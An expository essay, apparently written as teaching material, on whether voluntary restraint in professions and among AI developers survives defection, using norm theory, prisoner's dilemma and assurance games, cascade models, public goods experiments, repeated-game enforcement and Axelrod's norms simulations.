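# Voluntary restraint in professional communities: whether norms survive defection and unilateral use of AI

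## Norms, institutions and the games used to describe restraint

Voluntary restraint means not taking an action that would benefit oneself, because everyone is better off if nobody takes it. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large AI research conference, had some reviewers promise not to use large language models when judging papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 of these reviewers used the models anyway, and that the conference rejected 497 papers tied to 398 of those 506 reviewers.

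Scientists, engineers and companies make similar agreements and face similar problems, because some members cheat and some people never accepted the rule. Some observers expect restraint to break down when this happens. Others think that a community can enforce its own rules, or that holding back often serves each party's own interest and so needs little enforcement. "Unilateral AI use" means either using AI where one's peers have agreed not to, or continuing to build it while other companies hold back.

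### What a norm is

A norm is a rule that people follow on condition that enough others follow it and expect them to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri worked out the account behind this definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents it, a person who follows a norm holds two beliefs about the group:

- an empirical expectation: a large enough part of the group does conform in situations of this kind;
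- a normative expectation: a large enough part of the group expects her to conform, and may punish her if she does not.

A reviewer who follows the norm conditionally prefers to write her own reviews as long as she thinks that most other reviewers write theirs and would think badly of her if she did not. If she loses either belief, she may ignore the rule without feeling guilty. This could happen when she learns that half of them paste in a model's output, or when she finds that nobody minds.

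This conditionality separates norms from moral rules. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, notes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "all the other soldiers did it" does not excuse killing prisoners. Norms also differ from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. A driver who expects everyone else to keep right has a selfish reason to keep right too. Norms develop where individual and group interests conflict, and restraint by definition involves such a conflict.

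A conditional cooperator cooperates only if she believes that enough others do, and how many are enough varies from person to person. Her belief about the others can be badly wrong. In a 1972 study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. In the same way, a profession could abandon a rule that nearly all its members would have kept had they known that the others were willing to keep it too.

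The encyclopedia entry also gives an example of how a norm can collapse. A newcomer who cheats in a strictly honest community meets hostility and perhaps exclusion. But if a large band of thieves moves in, people stop expecting honesty from one another and lose their reason to be honest themselves.

Some philosophers leave behaviour out of the definition of a norm. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) hold that a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group holds attitudes that support a principle and a significant proportion knows this. By this definition, a rule against using AI could remain a norm even if most people broke it, as long as they still disapproved of using AI. Bicchieri's account is more useful for asking whether people will continue to hold back, because it ties what they do to what they believe others do.

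### Institutions and collective action problems

An institution is a lasting set of rules with the means to apply them, such as a conference, a profession or a treaty body. ICML, for example, had a written policy and the power to throw out papers. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on someone for breaking a rule, from a rebuke to expulsion. A norm on its own is backed only by informal sanctions, which Bicchieri says include gossip, blacklisting, ridicule and ostracism.

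An institution depends on its members' expectations even when its rules are written down. The philosopher Francesco Guala defines institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning that each person has an incentive to follow the rules as long as the others do (his view is also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By this definition, a code of conduct that everyone expects everyone else to ignore is not an institution.

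Both norms and institutions can help with a collective action problem, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. According to Bicchieri, a group that needs a norm will not necessarily develop one. If knowing the benefits of cooperation were reason enough to cooperate, she argues, nobody would use public services while dodging the taxes that pay for them.

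### Hidden violators and open rejecters

Defection is taking the action that others hold back from, and there are two kinds of defector. A hidden violator accepted the rule but breaks it in secret, as the 506 reviewers did. An open rejecter never accepted the rule, or renounces it, and defects in public.

Secrecy matters even among people who agree on what is right. Bicchieri and Chavez showed this in 2010 with a version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts or refuses it. Proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders would know they had used it. When responders could see only the resulting division, proposers most often chose to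 keep $8, since responders could not tell whether the proposer or the coin had picked that division. The stakes were small, but the same people played under each condition, so a difference in their principles cannot explain the result.

How far a community can police its members therefore depends on what it can observe. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) notes that resigning in protest is necessarily visible, that the owner of a loaded gun can show it or hide it, and that someone who refrains from fouling a public pond may be unable to prove it. He adds that discipline usually depends on whether others can monitor individual choices or only their total.

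Someone who openly rejects a norm is easy to detect but may be hard to punish. Ostracism, blacklisting and expulsion take away membership or the good opinion of members, and may not affect someone who wants neither. A hidden violator usually wants them, which is a large part of why he hides. Schelling also allows for people outside an agreement who know they are a dissident group and choose as a bloc. Such a group can give its members the approval that the wider profession withholds.

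ICML offered reviewers who were likely to reject its ban on using models a second policy that they could accept. This policy let them use models to help understand a paper and polish a review, and ICML placed nobody who strongly preferred it under the ban. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* states that an author whose paper requires model-free review must be willing to review without models too. The main penalty for violating the ban was rejection of a submission tied to the violator's reviewing, but 108 of the 506 violators had no such active submission.

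Hidden violators and open rejecters also affect their colleagues' expectations differently. If a violator is never caught, his colleagues go on believing that people keep the rule, whereas an open rejecter immediately reduces the number of people seen to follow it. If he also argues in public that the rule is silly, he may weaken the belief that people ought to follow it. Exposing a hidden violator is also risky, because colleagues may start to wonder how many others there are.

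### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two games cover most arguments about whether restraint can last. In each table below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst, and the first number in each cell is for the player who chooses the row.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays each player more whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

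| Prisoner's dilemma | Other holds back | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 if the other player holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who follow their own interest get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

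The assurance game, or stag hunt, swaps the top two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) ranks joint cooperation first, followed by defecting alone, joint defection, and cooperating alone.

| Assurance game | Other holds back | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now each player's best reply is to match the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual defection are both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. If we treat the numbers as amounts, and a player expects the other to hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above one half. Cooperation can still fail if the players doubt each other, even though neither wants to defect against a cooperator.

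Bicchieri's central claim is that norms turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Once people expect one another to cooperate, and may punish those who do not, defecting against a cooperator is no longer the best outcome. In her version, sanctions make it the third-best outcome, below joint defection. However, the argument describes a group that already has the norm and does not explain how the group acquired it.

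It can be hard for an outsider to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Schelling begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets in 1969. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. One player said that he didn't wear one because the others didn't, and that if the league required helmets everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Copying the others sounds more like an assurance game. Either game could leave every player without a helmet, but the remedies differ. In an assurance game, it may be enough for everyone to become confident that the others will switch. A prisoner's dilemma requires compulsion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. Repeated play can create that dependence, and the forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts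 are Schelling Problems* gives it as one reason for the claim in its title.

### A profession of 100

Communities have more than two members. Suppose a profession has 100, and each member who holds back loses 3 but adds 0.1 to everyone's payoff, including their own. If m members hold back, each of them gets 0.1m − 3 and each defector gets 0.1m.

| Members holding back | Payoff to each who holds back | Payoff to each defector |
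| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2.9 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 99 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 7 | – |

Restraint in a profession can be modelled as a many-person prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a profession has 100 members, and each member who holds back gives up 3 points but brings every member, including themselves, 0.1. If everyone holds back, each member gets 7, and if no one does, each gets 0. A lone defector gets 9.9. Whatever the others do, a member gains 2.9 by defecting, because they keep the 3 and lose only the 0.1 from their own restraint. Yet each member's restraint benefits the profession as a whole, since it brings the members 10 in total and only 3 is given up.

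For such a game, Schelling's paper defines k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by holding back together than they would if nobody held back, even though everyone else defects. Here a group of 30 would only break even, so k is 31. If 31 members hold back, they get 0.1 each and the 69 defectors get 3.1 each. Restraint can therefore benefit a minority even when most of the profession never joins, and even if the minority resents the defectors.

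A coalition of restrainers can be worth having without being stable. It is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The group of 31 is unstable because any member gains 2.9 by leaving, which returns the other 30 to a payoff of zero. A group of 100 is unstable for the same reason. With these payoffs alone, the only stable outcome is that nobody holds back.

Two features of the example do not carry over to every profession. One is that the figure of 2.9 stays the same however many members show restraint. Schelling notes that among whalers, the gain from staying outside a quota can grow as more of the others respect it, because they leave more whales to catch. When members split the cost of a lighthouse, joining gets cheaper as more join. The other feature is that k stays at 31 however many people enter the profession, because a newcomer who defects takes nothing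 from anyone. Schelling gives the example of a harbour that becomes congested when more than 40 vessels use it at once. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their ships are out at once, the ten holdouts bring the total to 40, and the scheme works. With 120 owners, it works only if all of them join.

The game becomes a many-person assurance game if members who hold back also shun defectors. Suppose that each member who shuns lowers every defector's payoff by 0.05 and leaves his own unchanged. Defecting while j others hold back now raises a member's payoff by 2.9 − 0.05j, which reaches zero at j = 58. A member therefore does best to hold back if he expects more than 58 others to do so, and to defect if he expects fewer. Universal restraint and universal defection are both equilibria. Since k is still 31, a group of 40 that holds back is better off than if nobody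 did, but each of its members would gain by leaving. In a group of 60 or more, members do best to stay and outsiders do best to join.

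## The argument that voluntary restraint unravels

Without shunning, each member of the profession of 100 gains 2.9 by defecting, and restraint disappears. Pessimists about voluntary restraint think most real communities are in this position. They argue that each member has an incentive to defect, and that competition removes or wears down the people who hold back anyway.

### Group size and the helmet vote

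The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As Dasdan (2025) summarises the reasoning in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, contributing to a shared good requires some sacrifice and barely changes the total, so each person does better by leaving it to others.

A larger group can make this worse because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from his own restraint. Suppose that a member gives up 3 units by restraining himself, and that this produces a benefit of 10 units, which the group divides equally. In a group of three he gets 3.33, so he restrains himself out of self-interest. In a group of four he gets only 2.5 and loses by it, and in a group of 100 he gets 0.1.

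Size has this effect only if newcomers dilute the benefit. If one member's restraint is worth 0.1 to every member however many there are, a bigger profession doesn't change that member's incentive. More members can even help, as in Schelling's example of a lighthouse that becomes more valuable as more ships risk colliding. The added value could reduce the number of owners needed to make the lighthouse worth paying for.

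People may also break a rule that they would vote for. Hockey players left to themselves skated without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favoured a helmet rule, according to the Taipei Times (2005). These choices are consistent because they have different consequences. A player dressing for a game decides only what he wears, and if he is in a prisoner's dilemma, he does better without a helmet whatever the others wear. When he votes, he decides for everyone, so he compares a game in which everyone wears a helmet with one in which nobody does.

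EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes players who care more about winning than about safety. They therefore leave their helmets off, even though the odds of winning are the same whether everyone wears a helmet or nobody does.

The real players also had other reasons for not wearing helmets, including vanity and fear of ridicule. After a teammate's head injury, Don Awrey of the Boston Bruins announced that he was going to start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling notes that he went on playing without one. Schelling also suggests that a rule would have removed the embarrassment, because a voluntary helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Either way, a survey showing that nearly all members of a profession favour a rule is weak evidence that they will follow it.

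### Hardin on conscience

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that a community cannot rely for long on people who hold back against their own interests. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is mainly about population growth. Hardin reasoned that if a society asks people to have fewer children, those with a conscience will comply and end up with fewer children than those without one. As long as children take after their parents, whether through inheritance or upbringing, each generation will contain a smaller share of people who would respond to the appeal. Hardin thought the same would happen wherever a society appeals to conscience to protect a shared resource.

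The argument applies to professions if students adopt their supervisors' practices. Suppose half the supervisors in a field refuse to use a forbidden shortcut, and those who use it place 20% more students in permanent jobs. If students copy their supervisors, the share of refusers falls to about 14% after ten academic generations, even though nobody changes their mind.

Selection matters more when restraint is a greater disadvantage. A reviewer who secretly lets a model write his reviews saves some time, but this probably doesn't improve his chances of getting a job much, so selection would be slow. A company that gives up a profitable product could lose investors and staff much sooner.

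Hardin described a faster process in *Tragedy of the Commons*, a later essay for Econlib. A single "nonangel" gains an advantage by pursuing his own interest. Some of the "angels" then see that they are losing out, and try to get their share before their competitors do. Hardin claimed that one nonangel is enough to spoil a commons for everyone when resources are limited. This is too strong as a general claim, because in the profession of 100, one defector lowers everyone else's payoff only from 7 to 6.9, and most of the damage would come from the angels' reaction.

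Hardin concluded that communities should replace appeals to conscience with "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Nobody relies only on robbers' sense of responsibility to prevent bank robberies. A helmet rule that players vote for and the league enforces would fit his description. He was therefore pessimistic about restraint that stays voluntary, but he thought people could agree to be coerced.

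### A race between AI developers

Coercion requires somebody with power over all the competitors, and there may be no such body when companies or countries race to build a technology. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety. The model works as follows:

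- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

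When µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins. When µ is small, a team can easily overtake a better one by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the equilibrium of this race when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds a risk ε of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

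With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. In the two-team race, both teams would prefer complete safety, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. But complete safety isn't stable, because a team whose rival is completely safe does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82. The rival's best reply is then about 0.70, and the cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5.

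Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when e = 1.

| Teams | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

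If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness, so the danger is greatest when all the teams happen to be weak.

Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

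Lower enmity always reduces the risk. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and µ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five.

These percentages follow from payoffs and probabilities that the authors chose for simplicity, so they don't estimate the danger from real AI development. In the model's equilibrium, teams keep some precautions and give them all up only as µ approaches zero. They can still take large risks that none of them wants, even though each team would be harmed by a disaster it caused. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could do better by building trust, merging or agreeing to take more precautions.

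In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Juvshik made a similar argument about the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. He noted that nobody could enforce such a pause. Companies that ignored it would get ahead of those that paused, and would still benefit from the safer development that the pause made possible.

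A company might also ignore a pause only because it fears that its rivals will secretly carry on, as in an assurance game. Proof that the rivals had stopped would then be enough to persuade it to stop too.

### How one rejecter can end restraint

Even a profession made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators can unravel. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of cascade in 1978.

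Suppose the members of another profession of 100 differ in how many others must hold back before they will do the same. One member needs no others to hold back, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to a member who needs all 99. If everyone holds back, each member sees 99 others doing so, which meets their requirement.

If an open rejecter replaces the member who required nobody, only 99 people still hold back, and each of them sees 98 others doing so. That is too few for the member who requires 99, so he gives up restraint. The rest now see 97 others, and the member who requires 98 gives up too. This continues until the member who requires 1 is left alone and also gives up. One rejecter has reduced the number of members holding back from 100 to zero, although the other 99 would have been happy to continue.

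How far the cascade spreads depends on whom the rejecter replaces. If he replaces the member who required 60 others, the cascade stops with 60 people holding back, because the most demanding of them requires only 59 others. If he replaces the member who required 99, nobody else leaves. The most valuable members are therefore those who would hold back alone or nearly alone, and Hardin's selection process would remove exactly these members.

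Restraint is much more stable in a slightly less demanding profession. Suppose nobody requires more than 90 others to hold back, so the members who required 91 to 99 now require 90. Nine rejecters then change nothing, whoever they replace, because the remaining 91 members each still see 90 others holding back. A tenth rejecter could cause a complete collapse. If the ten replace the ten least demanding members, the remaining 90 each see only 89 others holding back, so the members who require 90 stop, and the cascade continues until nobody holds back.

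The average member requires 49.5 others in the original profession and 49.05 in the sturdier one. A survey that reported only the average would miss that one person can ruin the first profession, while the second can absorb nine rejecters.

Schelling represented such cases with a curve that shows, for any number of people holding back, how many would prefer to hold back. Where fewer people prefer restraint than practise it, some stop, and the number holding back falls until it equals the number who prefer to. The process can also run upwards. In the original profession, the member who requires nobody else to hold back can start alone, the member who requires one other joins him, and eventually all 100 hold back. If the rejecter replaces the first of these members, nobody is willing to start.

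These calculations assume that members see accurately what others do and respond only to that. In practice, a false rumour of widespread cheating could set off a cascade even if nobody had cheated.

### Contributions in public goods experiments

Economists have measured how many people are conditional cooperators. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 University of Zurich students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

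Each student first decided how much to contribute without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen student's contribution came from the table, while the other three contributed the amounts they had first chosen, so everyone had a reason to take both decisions seriously. The game was played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

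A purely selfish student would write zero in every row of the table. Thirteen of the 44 students (about 30%) did so. Twenty-two (50%) gave more when the others gave more, and four of these matched the others exactly. Another six (14%) gave more as the others' contributions rose to about 10 tokens, and less as they rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

These results count against the simplest version of the pessimists' argument. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that people who care only about their own payoff do best by contributing nothing, whatever others do. Most of the Zurich students did not behave like this. Simple altruism does not explain their behaviour either, since it predicts that people give the same amount however much others give.

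Yet contributions decline over rounds in almost all public goods experiments that repeat the game. Fischbacher and colleagues found that some people contribute nothing and that most conditional cooperators give a little less than the others do, with only 11.9% of the entries in their tables above the others' average. They tentatively suggest that contributions decline because, when such people play repeatedly, each round's disappointing total leads them to give less in the next.

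Either cause would be enough to make contributions fall. Suppose three members of a group of four start by giving 8 tokens each and then match the average of what the others gave in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. The three matchers each give 5.3 tokens in the second round. Their contributions keep shrinking by a third every round, and after five rounds each gives about 1 token. Without the free rider, the group could keep giving 8 tokens indefinitely. But if all four members start at 8 tokens and then give 10% less than the others' average, contributions still fall to 4.7 tokens after five rounds.

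Free riders would also be hard to avoid. If 30% of people are free riders, only about a quarter of random groups of four contain none, and a random group of 100 almost certainly contains several.

The experiment had few participants, all students, who made anonymous decisions about small sums. People who choose a profession and spend years in it might be more willing to hold back, or might have more to gain by cheating. The decline over rounds is not limited to this sample, but the explanation for it depends on people's preferences staying the same as they gain experience. Fischbacher and colleagues checked this only by asking the students to fill in a hypothetical table afterwards, and the answers were almost the same as before.

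The pessimists could therefore be right that voluntary restraint unravels, even if they are wrong about human motives. Cooperation can decline when most people are not selfish, as long as they cooperate less in response to the people who are.

### Dasdan's five conditions

Dasdan tried to state exactly when a group gets stuck in universal defection. His working paper lists five conditions:

1. There are several independent decision-makers.
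2. Each chooses between cooperating and defecting, and defection harms the others.
3. Defecting pays each player more, whatever the others do.
4. Everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.
5. Structural barriers, such as the absence of any authority or of a way to check compliance, prevent enforcement.

Dasdan calls the result a "structural tragedy", in which universal defection is the only equilibrium even though everyone would prefer universal cooperation, and the situation persists unless something radical changes. He claims that the five conditions are both necessary and sufficient for this.

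The proof that these conditions are sufficient is short. If everyone always does better by defecting, anyone who cooperates would gain by switching, so universal defection is the only equilibrium. Condition 4 is that everyone would prefer universal cooperation, and condition 5 is close to an assumption that the situation persists.

Not all of the conditions are necessary. Dasdan argues that without condition 3, cooperation could be some player's best reply, which makes a cooperative equilibrium possible. But to show that condition 3 is necessary, he would have to show that the tragedy goes away without it, and it may not. Suppose player A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and player B has assurance game payoffs, with A's payoff listed first in each cell.

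| Mixed game | B holds back | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains by defecting whatever B does. B would rather hold back if A did, so condition 3 is false for B. But B can work out that A will defect, so B defects too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both players would prefer mutual restraint, but they can't reach it without a means of enforcement. The profession with one rejecter is the same game with 99 members in B's position.

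Dasdan's examples also fit his conditions less well than he claims. He includes bank runs, but a depositor has no reason to withdraw if everyone else leaves their money in the bank, so the best choice depends on what others do. He also includes hockey helmets, but a league that can make and enforce a helmet rule faces no structural barrier to enforcement.

He then argues that AI development meets all five conditions, and that coordinating it is harder than controlling nuclear weapons was. The theorem does not help to establish this, because showing that a particular AI developer would gain by continuing, whatever its rivals did, requires evidence about that developer.

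The error in the theorem both strengthens and weakens the pessimists' case. Restraint can fail even when only one party has a dominant reason to defect, so the danger is more widespread than Dasdan's conditions suggest. But changing that party's incentives may be enough to preserve restraint. If a sanction made defection unprofitable for A, B would hold back without facing a sanction.

### What the pessimists assume

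The case for unravelling is strongest when defecting has no effect on how others later treat the defector. Each team in the AI race chooses its safety level once, and the Zurich students played a single game with strangers. In repeated public goods experiments, players can respond to earlier choices, but they can usually stop cooperating with a free rider only by contributing less to the whole group. Colleagues in a profession often know one another, and can refuse to work with a particular person while continuing to cooperate with everyone else.

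Pessimists also assume that members do not punish defectors themselves. Hardin allowed for coercion, but as an agreed replacement for voluntary restraint. In the profession of 100, a little shunning was enough to cancel the gain from defecting once 58 others held back. People may be willing to punish defectors in this way, since Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that participants heavily punished free riders even when doing so cost them money and brought them no material benefit.

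Finally, the argument works only if some people gain by defecting whatever the others do. In the mixed game, restraint unravels because A prefers defecting alone to joint restraint. If A came to prefer joint restraint, perhaps because defecting alone would damage his reputation or expose him to an accident, both players could hold back and neither would have a reason to defect.

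## The argument that communities can enforce their own rules

Restraint disappeared in the profession of 100 because a member gained 2.9 by defecting and nobody treated him differently afterwards. Members of a real profession deal with one another for years, so they can base how they treat a colleague on how he has behaved. Optimists about self-enforcement think that repeated dealings and many people's willingness to punish cheats can together sustain restraint without a government to enforce it.

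### Repeated play in the profession of 100

Suppose the 100 members play the same game every year and agree that if anyone defects, they will all permanently stop holding back. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Whether it deters anyone depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. The chance of leaving also lowers δ, so a member with a 10% chance of quitting the profession each year has a δ of at most 0.9.

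A member who always holds back gets 7 + 7δ + 7δ² + ..., which adds up to 7/(1 − δ). A member who defects gets 9.9 in the first round and nothing in later rounds. Holding back is at least as good if

7/(1 − δ) ≥ 9.9, which means δ ≥ 2.9/9.9, or about 0.29.

This condition is not demanding, since a member could value next year's payoff at only 30% of this year's and still hold back. The members would also have reason to carry out the threat, because anyone who keeps holding back after everyone else has stopped loses 2.9 a round.

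A hidden violator may escape notice, however. Suppose that the others notice a defection with probability q. Defecting once still gains a member 2.9 now, but with probability q it costs him 7 in every later round, and those losses are worth 7δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint holds if

q × 7δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.9, which means q ≥ 2.9(1 − δ)/(7δ).

| Discount factor δ | Lowest chance of detection that deters |
| --- | --- |
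| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% |

At δ = 0.9, a community can miss 19 out of 20 violations and still deter them. But a member about to retire has a δ close to zero, so even certain detection would not stop him.

### Punishing only the defector

The low figures in the table depend on an enormous punishment. If one member defects and the other 99 keep to the rule, each of the 99 still gets 6.9 a round. If they carry out the threat, each gets nothing. They would each give up 6.9 a round to punish someone whose defection lowered each of their payoffs by 0.1, so they would be tempted to forgive him, and a member who expects forgiveness has no reason to hold back.

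Under the grim trigger, a single error also ends restraint. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance per round of breaking the rule by mistake or facing a false accusation. With 100 members, the chance that restraint lasts ten rounds is about 37%. A single person who openly rejects the rule causes the immediate collapse that the pessimists predict.

A penalty that falls only on the defector avoids these problems. Under the threat of collapse, a member who defects stands to lose 7 in every later round, which is worth 63 today at δ = 0.9. A fine of 63 would deter him just as well, and the other 99 could go on holding back. A fine of F deters if qF is at least 2.9, so a community that catches 10% of violations needs a fine of 29, and one that catches 58% needs a fine of 5.

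*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) points to a further advantage of selective punishment. If members can punish only by withdrawing their own cooperation, others may mistake the punishment for cheating, because the two look the same.

Few professions can fine people heavily, but most can exclude them from things members value. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of the British miners' strike of 1984, in which mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel.

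Exclusion can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round is the last. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which selfish players who can ostracise defectors cooperate in every round except the last. Without ostracism, a known last round normally prevents selfish players from cooperating at all. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

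### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises the result for the profession of 100. Roughly, if a game goes on indefinitely, and the players are patient enough and can see what the others do, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more on average than he could guarantee himself alone. In the profession of 100, a member who always defects never gets less than 0, so any feasible pattern that gives everyone more than 0 qualifies.

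Universal restraint, at 7 each, is one such pattern, but there are many others:

- All the members hold back every other year, and get about 3.5 a year on average.
- Sixty members hold back and get 3 each, while 40 defect permanently and get 6 each. The 60 put up with this because they would get nothing if their own agreement collapsed. This works if δ is at least 2.9/5.9, or about 0.49.
- Everyone holds back and also fills in a useless form that costs him 1, because the members treat a missing form as a defection. Each gets 6.

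Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, however patient the members are.

The theorem therefore refutes the claim that self-interest must destroy restraint, but it gives no reason to expect restraint in particular. It also doesn't explain how a group that has settled into defection could get out of it. Which equilibrium a community ends up in depends on what its members expect of one another, so the theorem makes Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations more important. The theorem also implies that a community's ability to enforce a rule is no evidence that the rule is good.

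### Axelrod's simulations of norms

In the earlier version of the profession of 100, members lost nothing by shunning a cheat. In practice, someone who reports a colleague spends time on it and may lose a friend. Each member therefore wants cheats punished but would rather someone else did it, which is a second collective action problem.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his programs and ran them for far longer than the computers of the time allowed. The basic simulation, the norms game, works as follows:

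- Each of 20 agents gets a chance to defect. Defecting earns the agent 3 and costs each of the others 1.
- Each of the others sees the defection with probability S. This probability varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent knows it before deciding.
- Anyone who sees a defection can punish it, which costs the punisher 2 and the defector 9.
- An agent has a level of boldness, which is the highest risk of being seen that it will accept, and a level of vengefulness, which is its probability of punishing a defection it sees.
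- After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies each and the least successful leave none. Copies occasionally mutate.

In Axelrod's simulation, vengeful agents tend to die out because punishing others lowers their own score and mostly benefits other agents. Bold agents are then rarely punished and take over. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got mixed results, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

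Axelrod then added a "metanorm", by which agents also punish anyone they see ignoring a defection. The punisher again loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9, and each agent is as likely to punish someone it sees ignoring a defection as someone it sees defecting. The norm took hold in all five of his runs. It also took hold in almost all of Galan and Izquierdo's runs by the hundredth generation, but usually collapsed over the longer period.

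A successful norm can fail because it leaves agents so few violations to punish. If everyone is fully vengeful, a defector can expect to lose 171 × S from being punished, while each of the others loses 2 × S from punishing him. Before punishment, he is 4 ahead of each of them, since he gains 3 and they each lose 1. He therefore ends up ahead of the others only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

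The only defections left are ones that hardly anyone can see, and an agent who ignores one of these is equally hard to catch. At S = 1%, ignoring a defection saves 2 and brings an expected punishment of only 1.6, so forgiving agents begin to do better. As vengefulness declines, boldness rises again. When there are no defections, vengefulness doesn't affect payoffs, so it can also decline by chance.

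Oddly, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because agents defected often enough to keep punishment worthwhile. By the same logic, a profession whose rule is almost never broken may have nobody prepared to enforce it when a serious violation occurs.

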